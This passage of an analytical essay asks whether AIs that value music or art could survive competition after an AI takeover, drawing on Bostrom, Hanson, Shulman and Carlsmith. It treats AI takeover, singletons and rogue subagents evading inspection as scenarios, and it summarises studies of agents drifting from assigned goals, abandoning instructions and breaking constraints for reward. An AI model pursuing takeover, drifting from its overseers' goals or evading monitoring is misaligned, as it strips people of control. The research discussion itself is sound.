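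Carlsmith concedes that he chooses the rival in these examples. A paperclip maximiser that also refuses to lie has no advantage over an honest composer. The assumption only needs to hold against agents that actually exist, and there may be few of them after a takeover. He worries most about locust-like agents, because a composer that copied their wastefulness would use up what it was competing for.

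Commenters have suggested other ways this strategy could fail. An agent has to understand a rival's strategy to copy it, which may be impossible if the rival is much more intelligent. A small power might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. An AI that cares what happens to the universe can't threaten this as convincingly as one that doesn't.

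One critic of the assumption uses a small game to show why threats are hard to copy. In the game, either the composer or its rival can win the universe. The composer values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and the destruction of both at 0. The rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Either can launch a reckless attack, which gives the attacker a 60% chance of victory and otherwise destroys both. The composer chooses first and can attack, wait or surrender. If it waits, the rival has the same options, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

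The rival would attack if it got the chance, since 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3. The composer can therefore expect only 1.2 (60% of 2) if it waits. Attacking is worth 1.8 to the composer and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders, even though the two have identical weapons.

The result depends on the composer seeing some value in its rival's victory. If it thought a universe of paperclips was worthless, it would gain nothing by surrendering and would attack. Strategy stealing works best when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. One defender of the strategy-stealing assumption thinks this is nearly true for agents that care mainly about resources in the long run. It is less true for an AI that mainly wants art to exist somewhere and whose rival also makes some art.

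### Patient agents with other goals

Crawford (2024) criticises Christiano's post in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Christiano inferred that the future will probably be good, because people who care about the long run will shape it and their values are mostly decent. Crawford points out that fanatics can care about the long run too.

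Crawford uses the replicator equation to show how much this matters. In one example, people who care about the long run and share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population, and everyone else is short-sighted. If their numbers grow 50% faster, they make up 60% of the population within ten years. A second example adds fanatics, who start as 0.2% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the people who share Christiano's values and 1 for the short-sighted. The people who share Christiano's values rise to just over 20% of the population and then decline, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

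Fanatics don't always win in this model. In another example, the decent planners start at 5% and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns growing at 2 and otherwise grow at 0.8. Each fanatical group averages only 0.92, so the planners overtake them, even though at any given time one of the groups is growing faster than the planners.

Crawford made up these growth rates, and he doubts that anyone has a principled way to estimate the real ones. But the examples show that patience protects whatever goals the patient agents have. If the AIs that like art crave it now, and the patient AIs want only paperclips, selection for patience would work against art.

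Crawford also doubts that patient agents would beat short-sighted ones. An agent that cares about the long run has more reason to hesitate before drastic action, because more is at stake and it knows how uncertain both the consequences and its own values are. Short-sighted agents can change the far future without meaning to. If an AI seized a neighbouring star system just to get metal for this year's probes, it might keep the system forever, while a more patient AI was still working out whether attacking was wise.

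### Why private saving may not be enough

Bostrom considers whether agents that value art could solve the problem by saving on their own. Governments don't usually tax investment to make people consume more, since people can decide for themselves when to spend. But Bostrom gives three reasons why saving might not work for agents that value art.

One objection is that others may take what an agent has saved, either openly, through a coup or a series of small attacks, or more subtly, by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. The objection is weaker against postponement, because an AI that puts off composing music is as productive as its rivals while it waits. It becomes vulnerable once it starts to spend, so no AI would want to start first.

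Saving also fails if the saver's values change. A love of music will last only if agents keep it over enormous periods and pass it on undiluted, or if as many agents acquire it as lose it. Suppose that with each doubling, 1% of the composer's successors lose interest in music and none regain it. After 120 doublings, about 30% would still want to make music. If 5% lost interest each time, only 0.2% would. Bostrom thinks error correction could make copying almost perfectly reliable, but an AI that learns and adds new abilities may change in ways that checking its copies for errors would not catch.

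Bostrom's remaining reason is free-riding. Suppose a million AIs each want music to exist in the distant future, whoever makes it. Each values a thriving musical culture at 100 units, and the culture will survive if each AI contributes one unit. If the benefit rises in proportion to contributions, an AI gains only a ten-thousandth of a unit from its own contribution. Each therefore spends its unit on something else and the music disappears, although all of them would have been better off contributing. With only two AIs, each would gain 50 units from its own contribution, so both would contribute. Free-riding is therefore a danger mainly when there are many AIs and they don't mind who makes the music.

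### Postponement without end

An AI that wants to make as much music as possible will never start if waiting always doubles the amount it can make. The economist Tjalling Koopmans found the same problem in the theory of growth and called it the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains how it arises. A planner wants the greatest total welfare over an infinite future, counts everyone equally, and expects the population to grow exponentially. Saving builds up capital that people can use up later in a splurge, and the later they do so, the more people there are to enjoy it. Since waiting longer is always better, the planner saves everything and never allows the splurge.

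The economist Pavel Potužák describes a similar result for someone with no impatience, whose present consumption falls to almost nothing, or to a subsistence level if there is one. An AI that needed a fixed minimum of music to keep working would make only that much.

Shiell's solution is to rule out any plan in which consumption later falls. This excludes splurges, because a splurge uses up capital and consumption has to fall afterwards. Without a future splurge, there is no reason to keep saving indefinitely. Early generations still build up capital, but later ones consume at the highest rate that can last indefinitely. An AI could adopt a similar rule by growing to a certain size and then making music at a rate it could sustain. The rule would stop the AI from waiting for a bigger splurge, but would not protect it from a rival that was still growing.

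The paradox depends on growth that never ends. Reachable matter allows only about 120 doublings, and after that, waiting produces no extra music. But fear of attack could continue after growth stops. If two AIs have divided a galaxy between them, neither may dare to spend 5% of its output on music while the other might be arming. Both could wait for as long as their stars burned, unless a secure defence left some resources for music.

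During a long wait, the AI might also come to value growth for its own sake, which Carlsmith suspects can be an advantage. Christiano had noticed that human organisations that value expansion for itself expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. An AI that trained every generation of its successors to grow, but never to compose music, might end up with successors that were very good at growing but had no plans for using the galaxies they acquired.

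An AI that could read its own goals directly might notice this in time. One that couldn't might do better to keep composing a little throughout the competition, to test whether its successors still wanted to. If it spent 0.1% of its output on composing, it would finish with 48% of the total against a pure competitor that started equal.

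## Expansion into space and the end of the race

An AI that puts off making music until the race for space is over will never make any if the race doesn't end. If there is always another unclaimed star, stopping to compose always means letting a rival have it. Hanson argued in 1998 that settlers at the frontier would use up much of the resources they reached to move faster. Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that settlers who meant to enjoy the universe later could keep up with any others, because only a limited part of the universe is within reach. Shulman is probably right that waiting would slow an agent down by almost nothing. It is harder to say how much would be left to enjoy, which depends on how often probes must stop on the way and whether settlers can defend the stars they hold.

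### Selection at the frontier

Hanson treats stars as oases in a desert. A seed, which is a probe that can build a colony, lands at an oasis and builds up machinery for a time $s$. The colony then launches new seeds, which fly a distance $x$ at speed $v$. Dust and breakdowns destroy most of them. Nobody enforces claims to empty oases, so the first seed to land keeps the oasis. If a colony has resources $R(s)$ to spend on seeds after time $s$, each seed uses up $C$, and $A$ seeds have to set out for one to survive, then each colony founds on average

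$$G = \frac{R(s)}{C A}$$

new colonies. Ignoring the time needed to land, the frontier advances at a speed of

$$w = \frac{x}{s + x/v}.$$

The settlers at the very front have the highest $w$ at which colonies still replace themselves. Hanson shows that $G$ must be exactly one there. If two seeds from each colony survived on average, some colonies could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, lose more seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would become the new front. Colonies at the front therefore grow enormously, and nearly all their seeds die in the desert.

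An AI that devoted even a little of its output to music would fall behind the frontier of settlement. Suppose each colony builds for 20 years and then sends seeds to start new colonies 20 light-years away, traveling at half the speed of light. Each generation takes 60 years, and the frontier needs 5,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. An AI that devotes 5% of its output to music needs about 21 years to build the same number of seeds. When its rivals reach the far side of the galaxy, it is more than 1,600 light-years behind, and almost every good star ahead of it is already taken.

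At the front, resources matter only for how much they add to the speed of expansion. A colony turns the resources it can use quickly into seeds, even if a slower method would get far more out of the star. It may also devote huge resources to protecting each seed. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger per light-year raises the odds to one in a million. A colony would use up to a million times as many resources per seed to achieve that. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A slower wave of settlers might later live off what remains, but at less than 79% of the first wave's speed it would reach less than half the volume in the same time.

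Like Bostrom's argument, the model needs independent settlers whose values differ or mutate, and many generations of selection.

### Staying behind

Ten years later, Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, described how our descendants might live a million years from now. He saw at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of those descendants. In his scenario, settlers at the leading edge spend little on luxuries, and most of their descendants eventually fall behind through bad luck. If those who fell behind used all their resources on unlikely attempts to catch up, the region behind the frontier would contain little except wreckage and abandoned colonies.

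But once the frontier is far away, a colony gives up very little by keeping some machinery at home, since seeds launched from there would probably never catch up with the frontier. Selection therefore works only weakly against staying put. If a colony keeps a thousandth of its machinery and has enough raw material left, it can rebuild the rest in ten doublings and then resettle nearby deserted stars.

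Hanson assumes that travel between stars takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed oasis would use more than it yielded. Long after the frontier has passed, a region's character would then depend on which early settlers stayed there and why. He calls the tendencies that made them stay somewhat arbitrary, because selection at the frontier works against them. They could include a taste for music or for counting rocks. He adds that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of stay-behinds over others, so the survival of settlers who value music would still depend on how secure their stars were.

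### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagined two advanced civilisations that start close together and begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could also expand at nearly top speed, and start creating these homes only after reaching the most distant galaxies available.

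The Eudaimonians' probes would differ from the Locusts' only in carrying instructions for what to do later. Any self-copying probe needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of engineering, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this data. Data storage could be a tiny part of a probe that also needs engines, shields and factories, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts and arrive less than four days later. Meteorite impacts and uneven distances between stars would affect arrival times far more.

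The instructions could be even shorter if they only told the probe to obey orders that arrived later from behind the frontier, but the probe would then need a way to reject orders forged by a Locust. Shulman, like Bostrom, expected error correction to keep such instructions intact through many rounds of copying.

### Why the size of the universe matters

In an endless universe, even a trillionth would be decisive. If the two civilisations start a distance $D$ apart and the Eudaimonians are slower by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the Locusts overtake them everywhere beyond a distance of about

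$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the Eudaimonians and the Locusts start ten light-years apart and the penalty is one in a trillion, this distance is ten trillion light-years. The Eudaimonians would keep a huge region within that distance, but the Locusts would get the rest, which in an infinite universe is nearly everything.

The real universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so a probe launched today could never catch up with galaxies beyond several billion light-years. The Locusts would need about a thousand times more room than that to profit from the Eudaimonians' instructions. The table shows how large a speed penalty would have to be before it mattered.

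| Speed penalty | Gap after ten billion light-years | What the gap would decide |
|---|---|---|
| one in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | almost nothing |
| one in a billion | 10 light-years | a few of the first stars in each galaxy |
| one in 100,000 | 100,000 light-years | most of a galaxy like the Milky Way |
| one in 100 | 100 million light-years | nearly every galaxy that both sides want |

An AI would also lose little by thinking before it launched its probes. If it reflected for a century, it would arrive about a century late in every galaxy, a gap of 100 light-years however far the probes flew. But a faster rival might use that century to stop it from launching at all.

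Hanson largely accepted Shulman's point in a comment. He wrote that agents that control a large part of the initial frontier can control a large part of whatever resources remain unburned, if they first compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis only once it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

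The wait could be long, because travel takes far more time than the 2,400 years that steady doubling would suggest. But an AI near home would not have to wait the ten billion years it takes to reach the last galaxy. If the frontier moves at 99% of the speed of light, a radio message sent $t$ years after the probes leave takes another $99t$ years to catch up with them. Anything sent more than about 100 million years after the launch would therefore arrive too late to help. After that, a home system could turn to music, with trillions of years of starlight left.

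### Burning a galaxy for speed

Locusts might gain much more speed by burning whole galaxies, perhaps 1% in Carlsmith's example. A lasting 1% difference in speed would decide nearly every contested galaxy, so a composer would have to burn galaxies too or lose the contested ones. Shulman accepts this for the early stages. His Eudaimonians burn resources as long as that increases the total they can eventually turn into happy lives. They stop as the universe fills up, because burning the last galaxy gains them nothing.

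The composer could therefore keep pace and still end up with very little music. Suppose settlers hop a million light-years at a time and fill a sphere with a radius of ten billion light-years, which takes 10,000 hops. Suppose burning a galaxy raises the chance of winning each galaxy settled from it, directly or through later hops, by one percentage point. A composer that wants as much music as possible would then burn every galaxy from which more than 100 others are settled, or about 97% of all galaxies. If the gain were a hundredth of a percentage point, it would burn only about 15%.

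The gain is likely to be small, because a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light can never go more than about 0.1% faster. Reaching 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99%, and reaching 99.99% takes about 3.3 times as much again, for only 0.09% more speed. One star could supply a small probe with this energy many times over, so burning the galaxy's other stars would add almost nothing to its speed.

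The physics of braking and surviving the trip is less reassuring. A probe that carries its own braking fuel must also accelerate that fuel at launch, and the amount needed rises very steeply with speed. Dust may also destroy very fast probes unless they have heavy shields. Nobody knows how much burning a galaxy's resources would help with either problem, and Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, leaves the question open.

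Fewer stops would make burning less useful. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in a single voyage. *Relativistic Colonization* discusses the opposite possibility, in which one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. Selection would act over only a few generations, compared with 5,000 in the earlier example, and settlers would pass few galaxies they could burn.

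*Space races* draws the same contrast between Hanson's short hops and long-range settlement, but warns that the long-range plan was not designed for speed, so competing settlers might choose a different one. If direct flights are possible and fast, Shulman's Eudaimonians would keep nearly everything they claimed. If probes have to stop often and extra resources greatly improve their chances, Hanson's wildfire scenario is closer to the truth, even for agents that would much prefer making music to expanding.

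### First claims

Direct flights would also shorten the part of the race that determines who gets what. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, suggests that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to drive explosive technological progress. It estimates that the sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it.

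If stars go to whoever arrives first and are easy to defend, the groups with the most power when expansion begins could keep their share indefinitely. If the stars were auctioned instead, the richest bidders at that point could lock in their wealth. In either case, selection would have little time to act on a slight handicap, so an AI composer that was ahead at the launch could stay ahead, while one that was behind might never get another chance.

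A short head start would not by itself win many galaxies, since a rival that launched a year later would be only one light-year behind on the way to each. The leader would gain much more by keeping rivals on the ground. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could do this to other countries. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the United States could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. The podcast also covers the advantages of industrialising the solar system first, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, and material that nobody has to launch from Earth. AIs that had just taken over would face much the same situation, though they might have fewer scruples about using force.

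*3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives a similar role to the first Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors around a star. According to one reader's summary, whoever starts building one has a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AI has already decided the outcome. Another comment points out that a related economic argument applies to an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade. With several AIs of similar size, the outcome is less certain. But if the leader won outright, competition would end before any probe left for another star, and whether music survived would depend on what the leader valued.

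### Defending a settled system

Claiming a star ends the race for it only if the owner can defend it without using all its resources. Suppose one unit of resources used for defence stops 100 units used for attack. An AI that values composing music could then hold off a rival with 50 times its resources, even if the rival put everything into the attack, and still have half its own resources left for music. If one unit of defence stopped only two units of attack, a rival with twice the AI's resources could force it to put everything into defence.

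Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defenders have the advantage in space. He is less sure, and worries about an arms race with Locusts that love building weapons for their own sake. In a comment on his talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave a perhaps 80% chance that defence has the advantage in most respects. He estimated that letting locust-like agents compete unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

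The reasoning behind the 80% is that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources. Whoever gets to some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of them, unless an attacker uses far more than the defender. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* also leans towards a defensive advantage, based on fundamental physics. Even a locust-like agent would have little reason to use the output of 100 stars to capture one, because it would end up with less to grow with.

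The 20% figure matches a one-in-five chance that attackers have the advantage and nearly everything of value is lost as a result. It leaves out what locust-like agents could take without a fight. If they reached half of all galaxies first, a perfect defence would protect both their half and the composers'. The estimate is therefore most plausible if locust-like agents are rare or weak when expansion begins.

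Greenblatt also discussed ways the defence could fail. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge incoming weapons, so an owner would have to build less efficient ones or devote much more of its resources to protection. An attacker might be able to make stars explode. Vacuum decay could destroy everything owned by an agent that values art, even if no attacker could breach its borders. Greenblatt put the chance that agents could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%, but counted it separately from the contest between attack and defence because nobody would gain resources from it.

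Shulman thought that insecurity might spoil only the slowest plans. An agent might want to draw energy from a star system over trillions of years, because computation becomes more efficient as the universe cools. If it couldn't hold the system that long, it could use up the resources quickly instead. An agent that valued composing music would make less of it in total this way, but it could make most of it before an attack arrived.

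### Meeting other civilisations

AIs from Earth might not be the only ones expanding into space. Forethought puts the chance that alien civilisations would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if life on Earth died out at around 50%. Carlsmith thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no signs of aliens is that life is extremely rare, and he wouldn't be surprised if there were nobody else within reach.

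An audience member at Carlsmith's talk asked what would happen if a civilisation limited competition at home to protect what it valued and then met aliens that had not. Carlsmith answered that the civilisation would lose to fully developed power-maximisers or be drawn into a wasteful arms race with them. But a civilisation could limit competition among its own members and still expand at full speed, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. If defenders have a strong advantage, such a civilisation would keep everything it had settled before the two frontiers met.

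## A single power in control

A civilisation can limit competition among its members only if some power can enforce the limits. Bostrom thought that if competition would otherwise eliminate art, play and inquiry, only such a power, which he called a singleton, could save them. An AI that defeated all its rivals would be a singleton, and it could put half its resources into music without being outcompeted. It would do so only if it valued music, and the music would last only if the AI's copies and distant colonies continued to value it too.

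### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

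Under this definition, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and an unbeatable superintelligent machine would all be singletons. So would a moral code that required its followers to favour one another, if it spread until everyone had a reason to adopt it. All of these could solve coordination problems that affect everyone. Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually.

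A singleton doesn't have to run everything. It could be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules so quietly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. To protect music, the rules would only have to stop agents that don't make music from crowding out agents that do.

### Why a local power is not enough

A group of composers might try to get the same protection by ruling one region and subsidising music there. Bostrom objects that selection would then reappear between regions. If two regions start with equal resources and one spends 5% of its output on music, it will have one sixty-fourth as much as the other once the other has doubled 120 times, just as a single composer would. Its laws protect composers from competitors within the region, but not from the other region. Eventually the subsidising region would become insignificant, disappear or repeal the subsidy.

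The musical region might also be at a disadvantage in war. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes clans of copied minds whose members willingly die for the clan. He imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a terrible prospect for inhabitants who care about their own survival, but a clan could regard it as routine because it would need fewer than four doublings to replace the dead. It could therefore take risks that a society of individuals who enjoyed their lives would refuse.

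Both problems are smaller if defence is much easier than attack, since a secure region can keep what it has. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is therefore too strong if the aim is for some art to survive somewhere. It is more convincing if the aim is to fill most of the universe with art, because faster regions would be the first to claim everything that has no owner yet.

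### A tax that makes music affordable

A singleton could try to prevent pure competitors from arising. Bostrom thought this hopeless as humanity's main strategy, because some people alive today would readily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He preferred changing the fitness function, which relates an agent's traits to how fast it multiplies. Laws already do this when they make some ways of life more profitable than others.

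The crudest way for a singleton to stop minds from outsourcing everything to unconscious modules is to ban outsourcing, but it would lose a lot of useful work. Bostrom considers it more efficient to tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth keeping, so that agents outsource only where the gain is largest. A singleton could also limit what non-eudaemonic agents may own, enforce everyone's property rights, and forbid the most dangerous types of agent without having to eliminate all the others. Even if robots without feelings owned property and increased their share of total wealth, the composers could still end up richer than they would have been without the robots.

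Suppose composers spend 5% of their output on music and pure competitors reinvest everything. A singleton taxes the competitors' output at a rate $t$ and divides the revenue among the composers in proportion to their output. If composers hold a share $x$ of all resources, each unit of their output earns a subsidy of $t(1-x)/x$, which they reinvest. The two types grow equally fast if

$$1 - t = 0.95 + t\,\frac{1-x}{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = 0.05\,x.$$

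If composers hold half of everything, the tax is 2.5%. Both types then reinvest 97.5% of what they produce, and their shares stay constant. If composers hold only 1%, a tax of 0.05% is enough. Everyone pays for the music in proportion to their wealth. With a slightly higher tax, composers would grow faster than pure competitors.

The tax slows the whole economy. At a rate of 2.5%, the singleton's domain would double 117 times while an untaxed outsider doubled 120 times, so its economy would end up an eighth the size of the outsider's. A local power could not keep this up for long, but a singleton has no outside competitors.

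Selection would continue inside the domain, and would favour whoever met the conditions for the subsidy with the fewest resources. If an agent could spend 1% of its output on noise that officials accepted as music, it would have about 28 times the resources of an honest composer after 120 untaxed doublings. The singleton would therefore need to be good at recognising music, and to remain so while others tried to fool it.

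### When one AI takes everything

If one AI takes over alone, the argument's first premise, that several independent agents remain, is false. The AI no longer has to arm itself against rivals or use up the resources of whole galaxies to expand faster than they do. If it spends time every day composing music, it grows more slowly than it could, but no rival gains from the delay.

An AI in sole control would protect only what it values. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and Millidge points out that nothing checks a singleton's values, so they can be completely idiosyncratic. A paperclip maximiser in control would have the same power to tax, subsidise and ban as an AI composer would, but no reason to use that power to preserve music.

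An AI that liked music might make none, even without rivals, if it liked something else more. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, and values a tonne of violins a thousandth as much as a tonne of paperclips. It will then turn all its steel into paperclips, because any steel used for violins would be worth more to it as paperclips. It would make violins only if each additional paperclip mattered less to it as the pile grew.

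A single winner offers more music on average than several would, but several offer a better chance of having some, as long as one that values music can defend what it owns. Suppose each AI that might come out on top has an independent 10% chance of valuing music. If one AI takes everything, there is a 10% chance that an AI that values music controls the whole universe and a 90% chance that it controls none of it. If ten equally powerful AIs remain, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them values music. The expected share held by AIs that value music is still 10% at the start, but competition may then reduce it.

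### Copies that start out identical

An AI that ruled a galaxy would act through enormous numbers of copies and specialised subagents. If these changed and began to compete, selection could start again among them.

Accurate copying is the easy part. Error-correcting codes store information with enough redundancy to repair damage. In the simplest version, a computer stores each bit five times and uses the majority value. If one stored bit in a million flips at random, the majority will be wrong for about one bit in 10^17. A mind of 10^13 bits would then pick up an error about once in 10,000 copies. The AI could catch nearly all of those errors by comparing each copy with the original before running it. Bostrom also suggests encrypting the control systems of self-replicating machines, so that a random change would almost certainly wreck the machine instead of producing a working mutant.

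This makes prevention more promising after a takeover by one AI than it was for humanity. A population of exact copies of one composer includes no pure competitors at first, unless the composer builds some.

But checking a copy against the original shows only that the two were identical when the copy began to run. Bostrom notes that a mind could change afterwards by learning something, acquiring a new ability or picking up an idea from others, and that modules from different minds might behave unexpectedly when combined. For example, the composer might connect its planning module to a new scheduling module that always puts urgent work first. Both modules could be free of errors, yet the combined mind might never get round to composing.

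To rule out all such changes, the singleton might have to ban experiments, enhancements and social reorganisation. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself. It would also be much worse for inquiry than for music. A static society could play the same symphonies for a billion years, but if its members couldn't learn anything new, they could no longer practise inquiry, even though the bans were meant to protect their love of it.

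### How much AI agents drift now

Language-model agents with identical weights (the numbers that training sets) can already end up pursuing different goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They told the models to maximise profit, while messages from people in the simulation urged them to reduce emissions instead. A score of zero meant that all the money was in stocks that served the assigned goal. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero for 30 steps.

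The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio, with its full history, after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the messages, now drifted as well. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

Another of their tests resembles postponement. The instructions told agents to minimise emissions for 32 steps as a means to an end, and then to switch to profit. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had handled the switch badly, most recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps. An AI colony that had spent ages building probes might make a similar mistake by spending its new income on music but never converting its factories.

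A simple test of obedience didn't reliably predict which models would drift. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following its original instructions when a user directly contradicted them, but it drifted in several of the other tests. A singleton that selected its subagents for obedience might get some that followed orders but absorbed the habits of whoever had the job before them.

These goals came from instructions, and goals that come from training may be more durable. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with their strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. The models tended to violate the instructions more often as the pressure continued. If this holds more widely, a singleton would protect music better by training its subagents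 to love it than by ordering indifferent subagents to preserve it.

Further training can change these deeper values too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested the safety of models before and after they trained on data they had generated, and every model became less safe. Nobody intended this, so an AI that improved itself this way might also lose a taste for music by accident.

Values also shift from one generation of models to the next. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and found that their measured values moved in different directions, depending on how developers trained them. In all three families, the values became more tightly clustered. Qiao, Ding and Fan gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and found that the families' answers grew more alike over time (*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution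 of Large Language Models*, 2026).

Bostrom mentions convergence on the same values as one way a singleton could form. These studies are weak evidence that such convergence will happen, because models with similar training data may give similar answers without having similar goals. They do show that sharing a developer isn't enough to preserve values from one generation to the next.

### Saved originals and short-lived police

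Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman described a way to resist such changes in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought summarises. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when most of the real uncertainty about its long-run future disappears. A ruling power could lock in a constitution by training an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and giving that AI the means to do so. The power would store copies of this AI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, it would reload the original to check whether they still served the constitution. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they had meant by the US constitution.

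An AI composer could save a copy of itself on the day it took power and let that copy judge all its successors, as in Bostrom's safety pact. Assadi adds that an AI whose goals had drifted could return to an earlier state. Judging successors this way works only if the saved copy understands their minds. After a million years of progress, a successor that had lost interest in music might easily deceive a copy that knew nothing of what had happened since it was saved.

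Shulman's clans avoid part of this problem by running each copy only briefly. A clan saves a mind whose loyalties it has tested thoroughly, makes as many copies as it needs, and regularly replaces them with fresh copies of the same saved state. Shulman thinks a clan could supply one such police officer for each of the other residents. A composer could use these police to protect play and art among billions of citizens, although the police themselves would have no time for either.

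Resetting a mind also erases what it has learned. For the police to improve, the clan must sometimes save a new version, which might have changed in a way that the clan's tests don't detect. Suppose this happens to one new version in 10,000. The chance that the police still love music after a century is then about 2.6% if the clan saves a new version every day, and 99% if it saves one a year. Because a singleton has no rivals, it can choose to learn slowly, which greatly slows drift.

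### Distant colonies and "mind cancer"

The difficulty of controlling subordinates has limited human empires. As Millidge explains, a pharaoh has to send a general to conquer new land, and the general may make himself pharaoh. An AI could send a copy of itself instead. It could stay in close touch with the copy on the same planet, but not across a galaxy.

Signals would take minutes to cross a Dyson swarm, so a swarm that tried to think as a single mind could have perhaps one thought every few minutes. Sending a question to the nearest star system and getting an answer would take almost nine years. A probe in a galaxy billions of light-years away could exchange only a few thoughts with its maker over many billions of years. Millidge concludes that how large a realm can keep consistent values depends on how well an AI can align its successors and how fast they diverge. An AI that expected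 its probes to diverge too much might not send them.

Distance would delay enforcement. If a colony 1,000 light-years from the capital rebelled, the news would take 1,000 years to arrive, and even a force travelling at almost the speed of light would need about another 1,000 years to get there. By then, rebel probes moving at half the speed of light could have travelled 1,000 light-years beyond the colony.

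Bostrom regards preventing defection by space colonists as a technical problem. A singleton could give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and one of those laws could require the colonist's descendants to share the desire. As technology improved, the checks on new colonists would become stricter, so the chance of defection would approach zero. The singleton could also delay settling distant space until its methods were good enough.

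The chance of defection would have to fall quickly. If it stayed at 0.1% per generation, fewer than 1% of lineages would still be loyal after 5,000 generations, the number Hanson's settlers needed to cross a galaxy in the earlier example. If it started at 0.1% and halved each generation, more than 99.7% would still be loyal. But if the number of colonies also doubled each generation, the expected number of new rebels per generation would stay the same.

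In a large enough realm, even a tiny chance of rebellion at each star produces some rebels. With 100 billion settled stars and a one-in-a-billion chance at each, about 100 would rebel. Loyal neighbours could respond without waiting for the capital, since they would have the same laws and vastly outnumber the rebels. If defence is much easier than attack, the loyalists might not be able to retake a rebel star, but the rebels couldn't take theirs either. The rebels would be most dangerous near unclaimed space, where they could expand without conquering anyone.

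Millidge compares such rebels to cancer. A body depends on its cells multiplying only when this benefits the whole, and cancer begins when some cells multiply regardless. Likewise, a subagent might start using the singleton's resources to copy itself. Alignment would protect the singleton from this, as the body's defences protect it from cancer.

The danger depends on how the rogue gains its advantage. Suppose it starts with a billionth of the loyal subagents' resources. If its only advantage is skipping the 5% that they spend on music, it must double about 600 times to catch up, far more than reachable matter allows. If it steals computing time and doubles its resources relative to theirs every day, it catches up in a month. Occasional inspections could deal with the slow rogue, but stopping the fast one would require constant monitoring.

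Bad habits can also spread between minds without the minds themselves being copied. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studied language-model agents that adapted to rewards after their initial training. Models that started out aligned moved towards unaligned behaviour, and current training methods offered little protection. Some agents abandoned their constraints because breaking them had repeatedly earned rewards, and in groups this behaviour spread by imitation. A singleton that rewarded its subagents only for output could cause the same drift, even with perfect copying and no rivals. To preserve music, it would have to make sure that subagents didn't gain by neglecting it.

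### Stagnation, tyranny and permanent error

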